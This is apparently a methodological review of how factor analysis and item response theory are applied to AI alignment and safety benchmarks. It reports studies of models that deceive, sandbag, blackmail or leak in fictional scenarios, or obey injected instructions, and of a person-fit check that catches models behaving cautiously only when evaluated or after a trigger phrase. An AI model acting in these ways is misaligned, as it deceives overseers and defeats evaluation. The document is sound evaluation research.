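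Thirty-six behaviors loaded positively on the general factor, with strategic deception and preference falsification highest at 0.96, and only self-preservation loaded negatively, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden conclude that models high on the factor show less self-preservation, but their scoring implies the reverse. In their example, a user asks whether the model would like its kill switch removed, and a model gets 5 for supporting the switch. A negative loading therefore means that models with good scores elsewhere do slightly worse here. The loading is also so small that self-preservation may have little to do with the factor. It corresponds to about 1% of the variance in self-preservation, and with 24 models a correlation of −0.113 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.49 to 0.30.

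### Weak correlations within OpenAI

Jagadeesh and colleagues mainly study a training method for making models broadly better behaved, and use the correlation analysis as part of their case for it. They compared 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 evaluations. Outside researchers made some of these, including DeceptionBench, a text-adventure test called Machiavelli, and a test of reward hacking in programming. Others were OpenAI's internal tests, which covered areas such as factuality, sycophancy, and health advice.

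The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. Shuffling each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times showed what would be expected by chance, with 95% of the averages falling between −0.019 and 0.029. The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with a chance range of 15.3% to 20.8%. The chance range is high because, with 13 models, at most 12 components can have any variance, so a component explains 8.3% on average even if the scores are pure noise.

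The scores share something, but their average correlation of 0.107 is too low for one factor to drive all 33 evaluations about equally. Such a factor would account for only around 13% of the variance. The component accounts for more than that, partly by chance and partly because some evaluations correlate strongly with each other, such as two tests of sycophancy from different sources. However, two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not correlate strongly.

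Jagadeesh and colleagues also left out one evaluation at a time, computed the first component from the rest, and used it to predict how the models would rank on the missing one. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.288 on average (chance range −0.098 to 0.097), which is clearly better than guessing but too weak to justify skipping a safety test. Some single tests predicted the others better than the rest did. The researchers' composite of seven traits, including truthfulness and corrigibility, correlated with the other evaluations at 0.25 on average and with DeceptionBench at 0.84.

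### The choice of respondents

Differences between developers alone can produce a strong correlation between test scores. Suppose models from three labs take one test of deception and one of harmful advice, and average 1 on both tests at lab A, 3 at lab B and 5 at lab C. Each lab has four models, one for each combination of scoring 0.5 above or below the lab's average on the two tests. Lab A's models therefore score (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5), (1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5).

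Within each lab the correlation is zero: a model that is bad on deception is as likely as any other to be good on harmful advice. Now pool all twelve models. The lab averages have a variance of 8/3, or 2.67, and because they are identical on the two tests, 2.67 is also the covariance. The deviations add 0.25 to the variance of each test and nothing to the covariance, so

r = 2.67 / (2.67 + 0.25) = 0.91

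A PCA of the twelve models would find one component that explains 96% of the variance. This component would be useful to someone who had a new model but didn't know which lab made it. But someone who knew the lab would learn nothing about harmful advice from the deception score. A similar limit applies when comparing fine-tunes of a single model.

Scores in Petrova and Burden's study differ a lot by developer. Anthropic's three models have overall scores between 4.33 and 4.66, and Mistral's three have scores between 2.92 and 3.16. Differences between developers make up about 85% of the variance in the published overall scores of all 24 models. If the developer made no difference, groups of these sizes would produce about 35% by chance. This doesn't prove that the correlations within developers are zero, as they are in the example. Petrova and Burden don't report those correlations, and three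 or four models per developer would be too few to estimate them separately for each developer. But the scores are public, so someone could subtract each developer's average from its models' scores and estimate the correlations from the pooled remainders.

Testing too narrow a range of models distorts the result in the other direction. In the earlier example of four invented misbehavior scores, deception and harmful advice load at 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor and correlate at 0.56. If an evaluator tested only models that were similar on that factor, so that the factor's variance was a quarter as large, the correlation would fall to 0.24 even though the factor affected behavior as before. OpenAI's models may be similar in this way, so the average of 0.107 does not rule out a general factor on which models from different developers really do differ. It does suggest that such a factor would be of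 limited help in comparing OpenAI's models with each other.

Models from one family are also not independent respondents. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs a family tree of models from their outputs alone, and reports that the tree matched the known families and that distance on it helped predict benchmark scores. Different families are related too, because new models learn partly from text that older models wrote (*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, 2024). By the usual correction for clustered samples, 24 models as similar within developers as these carry about as much information as nine independent ones. Random scores for nine respondents would typically give a first eigenvalue of 8 or 9, so the observed 22.28 is still far too large to be chance. But the individual loadings are very uncertain, because with nine respondents a correlation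 of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.89. When there are so few independent clusters, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating the results as a description of the models tested, as Jagadeesh and colleagues do when they limit their conclusion to their own set of models.

### The choice of tests and graders

The two studies also differ in what they measured and how. Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviors include overlapping ones such as deception, strategic deception, deception resistance, honesty and lying by omission. Eight of the 37 come from the non-manipulation category, with an average loading of 0.91. A table with five versions of deception will have a large first component if models differ in deceptiveness, however their other behaviors vary. The behaviors also share a format, a 1-to-5 scale and a judge,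 whereas OpenAI's 33 evaluations came from many teams with their own formats and graders.

A third study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), tested models from several developers, as Petrova and Burden did. Its tests of agent safety were built separately, more like OpenAI's. R-Judge tests whether a model recognizes unsafe behavior in records of other agents, InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The three pairwise rank correlations were 0.30, 0.02 and −0.33. Wang, Han and colleagues then added two capability tests and analyzed the ranks of the 18 models that had completed all five tests, and parallel analysis retained no factors.

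| Study | Models | Developers | Tests | Graders | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 9 | 37 behaviors from one project | One judge | 0.54 | 60.2%, above chance |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 13 | 1 | 33 evaluations from many teams | Many | 0.11 | 28.2%, above chance |
| Wang, Han and colleagues | 18 to 21 | 8 or 9 | 3 benchmarks from different teams | A different method for each | 0.00 | Within chance range |

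Having many developers was evidently not enough to produce a general factor in the third study, so it is more likely that the shared tests and judge partly explain Petrova and Burden's result. I would not claim more than that, because the study used only three benchmarks, and they deliberately target different behaviors.

The third study also shows how small samples can mislead. In its first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang, Han and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

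### The argument for a general factor

Someone who wants to use a general alignment factor to judge new models needs four premises:

1. Models that do well on one alignment test tend to do well on others.
2. A single factor accounts for most of this tendency.
3. The factor reflects how models are disposed to behave, rather than their capability or the way somebody graded them.
4. The disposition belongs to each model individually, so it should also connect the behaviors of models that were not in the study.

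If all four claims are true, an evaluator can run a few tests and estimate the rest. Petrova and Burden suggest that a few well-chosen behaviors could stand in for all 37, and that a model's general score might predict behaviors nobody has tested. Their data support the claims about positive correlations and a single factor. OpenAI's data support the first only weakly and give little reason to believe the second. The main objections concern behaviors that barely vary, capability, the shared judge, and developers who train for everything at once.

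### Ceiling effects

Nearly every model scores close to the maximum on several of the behaviors Petrova and Burden measure. The table shows the four easiest behaviors they list and the six hardest, excluding sycophancy. The spread is the difference between the best and worst models' scores.

| Behavior | Average score | Spread | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy protection | 2.56 | 3.78 | 0.81 |
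| Commercial optimization | 2.74 | 2.76 | 0.80 |
| Strategic deception | 2.96 | 3.68 | 0.96 |
| Long-horizon sabotage | 3.12 | 3.68 | 0.93 |
| Prefill attacks | 3.17 | 2.96 | 0.49 |
| Self-preferential bias | 4.58 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Corrigibility | 4.60 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Harmful content | 4.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Evaluation awareness | 4.83 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Behaviors whose scores vary little have low loadings, probably because much of their small variation is noise. Prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, are the exception. Scores for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, are also near the ceiling, and sandbagging has the lowest positive loading, 0.23.

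Ceilings like these tend to lower correlations, so they are unlikely to have created the general factor. But they leave the factor untested where an evaluator might need it most. If a fine-tuned model started sandbagging, scores from 24 models that hardly ever sandbag would be very little help in predicting whether its deception score would give a warning. Petrova and Burden reply that current models may really handle these situations well, or that the scenarios may need to be harder.

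Harder tests can raise the correlation between alignment scores. Wang, Han and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) with a single template, and 11 of 22 models got the maximum score by refusing every request. The correlation with AgentHarm scores, adjusted for capability, was 0.50. Averaging over three templates removed this ceiling, and the correlation rose to 0.72.

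### Capability

A more capable model may get better alignment scores without having better dispositions. In the startup scenario, for example, a model has to notice that the business loses $90 on every customer. A model that cannot do the arithmetic will help polish the pitch and look sycophantic. On AgentHarm, a less capable model can look safer, because a failed attempt at a harmful task counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable of the 18 models tested, scored safest.

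Researchers found general factors in capability scores before anyone looked for one in alignment scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.56. It settled on three factors (comprehension, language modeling and reasoning), all of which rose with model size, but the fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26). Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed 591 models on 12 tests. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), their average correlation was 0.73, and their general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmarks with the first component of 12 capability benchmarks, which explained 71% of the variance among chat models. Two measures of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot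 Arena, correlated with that component at 0.79 and 0.62, while the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

More recently, Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the capability factor often just stands in for model size. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so Krakauer removed the linear trend over time from each benchmark, and the figure fell to 77%. The share of variance explained also fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those from the following six months. Krakauer attributes this drop to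 developers specializing, but there were only seven models in each period, so it could well be chance. The effect of the time trend is easier to believe, and neither alignment study corrected for that trend.

Petrova and Burden checked whether the general alignment factor was related to capability. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation was 0.72. They note that capability therefore accounts for about 52% of the variance in the factor and leaves nearly half unexplained. With 19 models, however, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.89, so capability could account for between 16% and 78% of the variance.

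A rough calculation suggests that the behaviors would still correlate if capability were held fixed. Their average correlation would fall from 0.54 to about 0.35, assuming capability is related to the behaviors only through the general factor. There would still be a general factor, but it would be a good deal weaker.

Jagadeesh and colleagues averaged each model's standardized scores on science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering, then removed the part of every alignment score that this average could predict. The mean correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063, and the correlation between predicted and actual rankings on a left-out evaluation fell from 0.288 to 0.165. Both correlations stayed above the ranges expected by chance. The first component's share barely changed, at 28.8%.

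More capable models sometimes score worse on safety. In Wang, Han and colleagues' original set of 21 models, more capable models were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety). The correlation weakened to −0.16 when newer models were added, bringing the total to 40. Evaluators who adjust for capability therefore have to estimate its effect on each test separately, and the estimates may change as new models are released.

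### A shared judge

Claude Opus 4.5 scored all 37 behaviors, including those of Claude models, which took two of the top three places. Petrova and Burden also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 of the conversations. The scores from these two judges correlated with Opus 4.5's at 0.77 and 0.72, and all three judges rated Claude models 0.34 to 0.39 points higher than other models. After adjustment for how leniently each judge scored, this gap was 0.01 points larger in Opus 4.5's scores than in the other judges'. On 50 conversations that people also rated, the average human score correlated with Opus 4.5's at 0.84.

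This is good evidence against favoritism, but a general factor could come from a different kind of bias. If a judge gives higher scores to a careful, measured tone, a model that writes that way may score slightly higher on every behavior, which will look like a common disposition. Judges from other companies may well have the same bias, and comparing them would then not reveal it. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that judges may share blind spots. They also found that people and Claude often agreed on a score but disagreed about what the model had done wrong. Agreement on the specific failings was 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

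To test whether a shared taste in style explains why the judge's scores correlate, one could score some behaviors without a language model, for instance by checking whether an agent sent private data to a stranger. If those scores correlated with the judge's scores on other behaviors about as strongly as the judge's scores correlate with each other, a shared taste in style could not be the reason.

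### Developers who train for everything at once

Scores may also correlate across released models only because some developers do more safety training than others. Petrova and Burden acknowledge in their limitations that the correlations could reflect either a single underlying property or developers applying similar training to many targets.

Wang, Han and colleagues found signs of a developer effect that capability does not explain. They ranked models by how often the models avoided blackmail and leaking, and separately by how well they resisted jailbreaks, then adjusted both rankings for capability. Differences between developers accounted for roughly 34% of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking ranking and 57% in the jailbreak ranking. They caution that their capability measure covers only static knowledge and that each developer contributed few models, so the cause could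 be something other than training policy.

If training policy causes the general factor, the factor still describes released models, and a customer could use it to choose between two companies. It would not help someone evaluating a fine-tuned model. Of the three studies, the OpenAI study comes closest to comparing models from a single developer, but successive releases may still have improved on many targets at once, which could explain part of its average correlation of 0.107.

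## Item response theory applied to safety tests

Item response theory (IRT) analyzes responses to individual prompts, whereas factor analysis usually starts from one number per behavior, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. IRT expresses the probability of each response as a function of the model's latent trait and the prompt's properties. An evaluator can then see which prompts distinguish one model from another and compare models that answered different prompts.

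### The two-parameter logistic model

The usual choice for pass-or-fail items is the two-parameter logistic model (2PL):

P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability of passing, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. θ (theta) is the respondent's position on the trait, which IRT texts call "ability" even when the trait is a disposition. By convention, θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, like a factor. The item's difficulty, b, is the position at which a respondent has a 50% chance of passing, and its discrimination, a, determines how steeply the probability rises around that point.

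On a refusal test, a model passes an item by refusing a harmful request, so a difficult item is a request that only strict models refuse. For an item with discrimination a = 2 and difficulty b = 1, a model at θ = 0.5 refuses with probability σ(−1) = 0.27, a model at θ = 1 with probability 0.5, and a model at θ = 2 with probability 0.88.

How much a response reveals about θ depends on the item's information:

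I = a²P(1 − P)

For this item, the information is 4 × 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.79 at θ = 0.5 and reaches its peak of 1 at θ = 1. At θ = −1 it is 0.07, because such a model nearly always complies and the evaluator learns little from one more compliance. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Ten items like this one would give a standard error of about 0.32 for a model at θ = 1. For a model at θ = −1 the standard error would be 1.19, which is more than the spread of the trait.

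### Several traits at once

Multidimensional IRT gives each respondent several traits and each item a discrimination on every one of them:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + … + aₘθₘ + d)

The intercept d replaces the difficulty parameter. This model is nearly equivalent to a factor analysis of binary scores. Suppose an unobserved continuous score lies behind each response, follows the common factor model, and produces a pass whenever it exceeds a threshold. If the part of the score that the factors don't explain is normally distributed, the probability of passing almost exactly follows a logistic curve. With one factor, a loading of λ corresponds to a discrimination of about 1.7λ / √(1 − λ²), so the item with a = 2 has a loading of about 0.76.

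Running an ordinary factor analysis on the raw passes and fails is riskier, because correlations between binary scores depend on how many models pass each item. If 90% of models pass one item and 50% pass another, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.33, even if a single trait fully determines both responses. Easy items then correlate mainly with other easy items, and the analysis may produce a factor that reflects only difficulty. IRT avoids this by estimating difficulty separately.

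### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

The largest study of this kind is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026). They collected responses from up to 192 released chat models to 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks. They then removed prompts that no model answered or on which all models scored the same, which left 5,067. On every benchmark, a score of 1 meant that the model gave the response the benchmark rewards.

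With far more items than models, the estimates are unstable. If every model above some point passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of a grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore used priors that penalize extreme values.

To test whether the priors helped, they fitted the 2PL separately to two random halves of the models, took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and measured how much of it those items kept in the other. Without the priors, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With the priors, they kept 68% and 76%. The prompts that discriminate best in an unregularized fit are therefore mostly ones that scored high by chance.

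Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first fitted a separate 2PL to each of eight benchmarks, which gave each language model one ability estimate per benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis with an oblique rotation on the 134 models that had a valid score for every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly (RMSEA 0.32). Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97. Parallel analysis retained three factors in one version and two in another, and RMSEA always stayed above the usual threshold for close fit.

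| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring method | Items | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness (negative) |
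| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity score | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | 200 | Contextual harm |

### The negative loading of over-refusal

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, but their correlations with ability on OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found the same trade-off with different tests, with a correlation of 0.84 between safety scores and over-refusal rates. A high score on this factor therefore means that a model refuses readily, not that it is good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

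The trade-off is probably avoidable. *OR-Bench* (2024), which introduced the over-refusal prompts, calls refusal "a false binary", because a model can often respond without refusing or giving the harmful answer.

Averaging HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard without first making their scores run in the same direction cancels much of what they have in common. The three correlations among them average −0.18, and a test of 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the models' ranking on the plain average with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the average correlation to 0.78 and the agreement in ranking to 0.96. But the reversed average measures strictness, so a model that refused everything would get the top score.

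### Whether the third factor comes from the scoring

The third factor comes from AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which correlate at 0.58. They are also the only two benchmarks that used string matching, in which a program counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot help". AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, so its content gives little reason to separate it from the other refusal tests.

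A model that refuses in unusual words would score too low on both benchmarks, and that alone would make their scores correlate. The size of this error differs between models. *INSEP* (2026) compared a keyword matcher with a language model judge on 500 harmful prompts. They agreed on 88% of one model's replies but only 65% of another's, mainly because the second model often gave evasive non-answers that the matcher missed. The judge also made mistakes, including at least 37 on the first model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that string matching detects refusals to some extent but is largely ineffective at identifying compliance. For example, it can count a nonsensical reply as a successful attack.

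A rough calculation shows that scoring could account for the whole factor. If AdvBench and Health-ORSC each loaded at 0.49 on refusal strictness and at 0.58 on an unrelated habit of refusing in stock phrases, the two tests would correlate at 0.49² + 0.58² = 0.58. The factor they share would correlate with refusal strictness at about 0.65. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report the same two correlations.

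All three factors correspond to differences in scoring method. The four benchmarks on the first factor used language models as judges, and the two on the second used smaller automatic scorers, a classifier and a similarity score. Those two scorers have no obvious bias in common, so shared bias is a less likely explanation for the second factor. But "truthfulness" is an odd name for something that TruthfulQA shares with a test of refusing harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names summarize the loadings and are not necessarily validated constructs.

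AdvBench and Health-ORSC do not share the trade-off with over-refusal, which suggests that the third factor is real. Differences in phrasing would weaken that trade-off but should not remove it. A language model could rescore the saved responses to both benchmarks at little expense. If the factor came from string matching, AdvBench should then group with the other refusal tests.

### Two dimensions or three

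The two-stage analysis assumes that no prompt depends on more than one ability. To check this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted multidimensional IRT directly to the responses of the 134 models to 5,055 prompts, allowing each prompt to depend on any number of the abilities. They then tested how well each version predicted the responses of models left out of the fitting. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual responses was 0.660 with one dimension, 0.674 with two, 0.681 with three and 0.684 with four. BIC, a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, was best with two dimensions.

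With about 677,000 responses, even the small increase from 0.660 to 0.674 is strong evidence against a single dimension. The evidence for a third dimension is weaker, and the researchers say they "cannot cleanly adjudicate between two or three dimensions". The item-level check also used the same scores as the main analysis, so it cannot show whether string matching produced the third factor.

A single benchmark may measure more than one trait. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, fitted IRT models to the HarmBench responses of 81 language models. Their best model with a single trait gave held-out responses an average probability of 0.72, compared with 0.77 for a model with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text.

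The copyright trait was the most distinct. It correlated at 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two traits, which correlated at 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues explain that reproducing a copyrighted text depends mostly on what a model memorized in training. When they removed the copyright items, adding a second trait raised the average probability only from 0.746 to 0.757. Judging by the item counts, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues left out the copyright items, so treating their version of HarmBench as a measure of a single ability is probably a tolerable simplification.

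### Short and adaptive tests

Most prompts carry little information about most models, so a few well-chosen ones can stand in for a whole benchmark. A static test gives every model the same informative prompts. An adaptive test picks each prompt in light of the responses so far:

1. Start with an estimate of θ = 0, the average.
2. Give the model the prompt with the most information at the current estimate.
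3. Update the estimate from the response, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

With the earlier item (a = 2, b = 1) and a standard normal prior for θ, a refusal raises the estimate of θ from 0 to 1, and the test presents a more difficult prompt next. Compliance lowers the estimate only to −0.17, because an average model would comply 88% of the time.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated the items on three quarters of the models and tested the short versions on the rest, over 20 random splits. The table compares static 25-item tests with sets of 25 random items. The error is the root mean squared error in predicting the full score, and the rank correlation measures agreement with the full ranking.

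| Factor | Error, selected items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, selected | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptive items predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The researchers say this cuts the cost of evaluation by 97% to 99%, but ten random items cut it by just as much. IRT's advantage is the lower error, and this advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% at 25 items. At 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing helped more with predicting the average of all eight (with OR-Bench-Hard reversed), where 25 adaptive items did as well as about 55 random ones. The static test of that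 average did better than random selection up to 50 items and worse beyond that.

A random split will often leave a close relative of a held-out model in the calibration set, because the roster includes 36 Qwen models and lists both "gpt-4o-mini" and "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". Errors would probably be larger for models from an unfamiliar family. None of these results concern new fine-tunes.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested the same idea on six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models each. They asked how many adaptively chosen items it takes to rank ten held-out models closely enough to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark.

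| Benchmark | Items | Adaptive items needed for 0.90 | Random items at that length | Random caught up after about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.74 | 38 items |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.79 | 260 items |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 | 9 items |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached by 3,000 | 0.97 | 68 items |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 | 63 items |
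| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 | 234 items |

Spagliardi and colleagues attribute the impressive result for AIR-Bench to its small number of highly discriminating items, which adaptive selection finds immediately and a random sample includes by chance once it is large enough. The result for SafetyBench was poor, possibly because only 19 models were available to calibrate more than 11,000 items.

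On HarmBench, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear benefit for score accuracy at ten items, while Spagliardi and colleagues found almost no benefit for rankings. The studies also used different sets of models and items, so their results don't necessarily conflict. An evaluator who can run a hundred items per benchmark usually has little to gain from adaptive selection.

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted one trait per benchmark, but they concede that safety may not be a single trait. WMDP is a good reason to doubt that it is. It asks multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and it counts wrong answers as safe, so its "safety" score largely measures ignorance of biology.

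### Person-fit

An estimate of θ is of little use if the fitted model doesn't describe the respondent. For example, suppose three items have a = 2 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and refusing a request counts as a pass. A language model that passes the two easiest items and fails the hardest gets the same estimate of θ as one that passes the two hardest and fails the easiest. But the second pattern is 55 times less likely than the first, whatever θ is.

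Person-fit statistics extend this comparison to whole tests. A common one, l_z, takes the log-probability of all the responses at the estimated θ, subtracts the value expected for a respondent at that position, and divides by the standard deviation. A strongly negative value means that the responses do not fit the model, although it gives no reason. (Differential item functioning is a separate problem, in which an item works differently for a whole group of respondents.)

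Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models they had instructed to be as cautious as possible because somebody was evaluating them. They set the cutoff to flag 10% of ordinary models. The check caught 90% of runs in which the caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, and 97% of runs in which the caution applied only after a trigger phrase. When the caution applied to every item, the check caught 35%, because a model that refuses more of everything looks like an ordinary strict model. Only a comparison with an earlier estimate of θ could reveal most of those cases. These models were following a prompt, and a model trained to evade such checks might be harder to catch.

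### Traits that are bad at both extremes

The 2PL assumes that the probability of success rises with the trait being measured. This suits an ability, but not a propensity such as risk aversion on a task where too much and too little both cause failure. If half the models in a table are too cautious and the other half are equally reckless, their success rate will not correlate with risk aversion, and neither a 2PL nor a factor analysis of success rates will find the trait.

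Romero-Alvarado and colleagues solve this by multiplying a rising curve by a falling one:

P = A σ(a′(θ − l)) σ(a′(u − θ))

Here l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band of propensity levels that lead to success. If r is half the band's width, then a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)². These adjustments make P exactly 1 in the middle of the band and roughly 0.5 at its edges, however wide the band is. For a band from −1 to 1 with a = 1, P is 1 at θ = 0, 0.57 at either edge, and 0.07 at −2 or 2. If one limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary 2PL.

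Refusal fits this pattern well. To pass a HarmBench item, a model must be stricter than some level, and to pass an over-refusal item, it must be less strict than some level. If both responses depend only on strictness, the probability of passing both is a rising curve times a falling one, which is the same formula without the adjustments. The 2PL can describe each benchmark separately, with a negative discrimination for over-refusal, but it cannot describe success on both together.

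Estimating two limits for every item from a small population of models would be difficult, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each item against a written rubric, on a scale from −3 to 3. That leaves only θ to estimate from a model's responses. They used system prompts to instruct twelve models to show each of four propensities at seven levels, and in most cases the measured level correlated with the instructed one at 0.9 or more. There were some clear failures, including one NVIDIA model's introversion, for which the correlation was 0.12.

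Replacing a band with its midpoint also loses information. For example, an item that only a perfectly neutral model can pass and an item on which the propensity makes no difference both have a midpoint of 0. When classifiers were tested on predicting a model's successes, using midpoints instead of bands made the predictions slightly but fairly consistently worse.

Adding information about propensities improved prediction only slightly overall. On six ordinary benchmarks, the researchers compared a classifier given each item's capability demands with one also given the item's bands for three propensities. They measured accuracy as the chance that the classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The bands added 0.019 on benchmarks left out of training and a negligible 0.0015 on new items from benchmarks used in training. The bands are ratings of the items,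 not estimates of the models' positions, so these gains are only indirect evidence that a θ measured on one test carries over to another.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the method to 28 propensities and 8,376 items but does not yet estimate any model's level of these propensities. GPT-5.1 rated the items without seeing their intended bands. Both of its limits matched the intended ones for 30.5% of items and were within one level of them for 83.2%. Every item was written with one limit at the end of the scale, so none was designed to detect both too much and too little of a propensity. The ordinary 2PL would describe such items about as well as the two-sided curve does, so a proper test of that curve will require items with both limits inside the scale.

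## Testing whether a measure means the same thing across groups

An evaluator who places a new fine-tune on a scale built from older models has to reuse the older models' loadings or item parameters. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), for example, holds the difficulty and discrimination of every item fixed when it estimates the ability of a previously unevaluated model. Reusing these values is valid only if the items relate to the trait in the same way for the new model as for the older ones. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance and usually test it with confirmatory factor analysis (CFA).

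### Confirmatory factor analysis

In confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), the analyst specifies a factor structure, then tests whether it fits the data. Suppose the analyst has three tests of deception and three of harmful advice, and believes that each set measures its own factor. In an exploratory analysis, all six tests could load on both factors, and the analyst would rotate the solution to see whether the two sets separated. In CFA, the analyst sets six of the twelve loadings to zero, one for each test on the factor it isn't meant to measure. Under this model, a deception test can correlate with a harmful-advice test only if the two factors correlate.

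Fixing these loadings at zero rules out rotation, since almost any rotation would make them nonzero. It also makes the model easier to refute. Six tests have 15 correlations. The exploratory model with two factors has 11 free parameters, which leaves four degrees of freedom. The confirmatory model has only seven (six loadings and one correlation between factors), which leaves eight. If one of the deception tests also depends on the harmful-advice factor, the exploratory model can account for this with a second loading, but the confirmatory model fits worse.

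Analysts judge the fit with the same indices as before, mainly CFI and RMSEA. A good fit doesn't prove the structure correct, because a different structure might fit equally well. An analyst who keeps adding loadings until the fit is acceptable is doing exploratory analysis again. As in exploratory analysis, the estimates may fail to converge or include impossible values, such as a correlation above 1 between two factors.

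### The four levels of invariance

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, use a definition from the psychometrician William Meredith. In the notation used so far, it is

F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

where F is the distribution of the scores x, η is the respondent's position on the factor, and g is its group. Once you know the respondent's position on the factor, knowing its group tells you nothing more about its likely scores. The groups can still differ in their average scores, as long as the whole difference comes from the factor.

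To test whether a measure means the same thing in two groups, an analyst fits the same confirmatory model to both groups at once and requires more of its parameters to be equal across them at each step. One of these parameters is the intercept, the average score of respondents who are at zero on the factor.

| Level | What must be equal | What the analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which loadings are zero | Only which scores belong to which factor |
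| Metric | Also the size of the loadings | How factors vary and how they relate to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average positions on the factors |
| Strict | Also the variance of the leftover parts | The spread of raw scores and the correlations between them |

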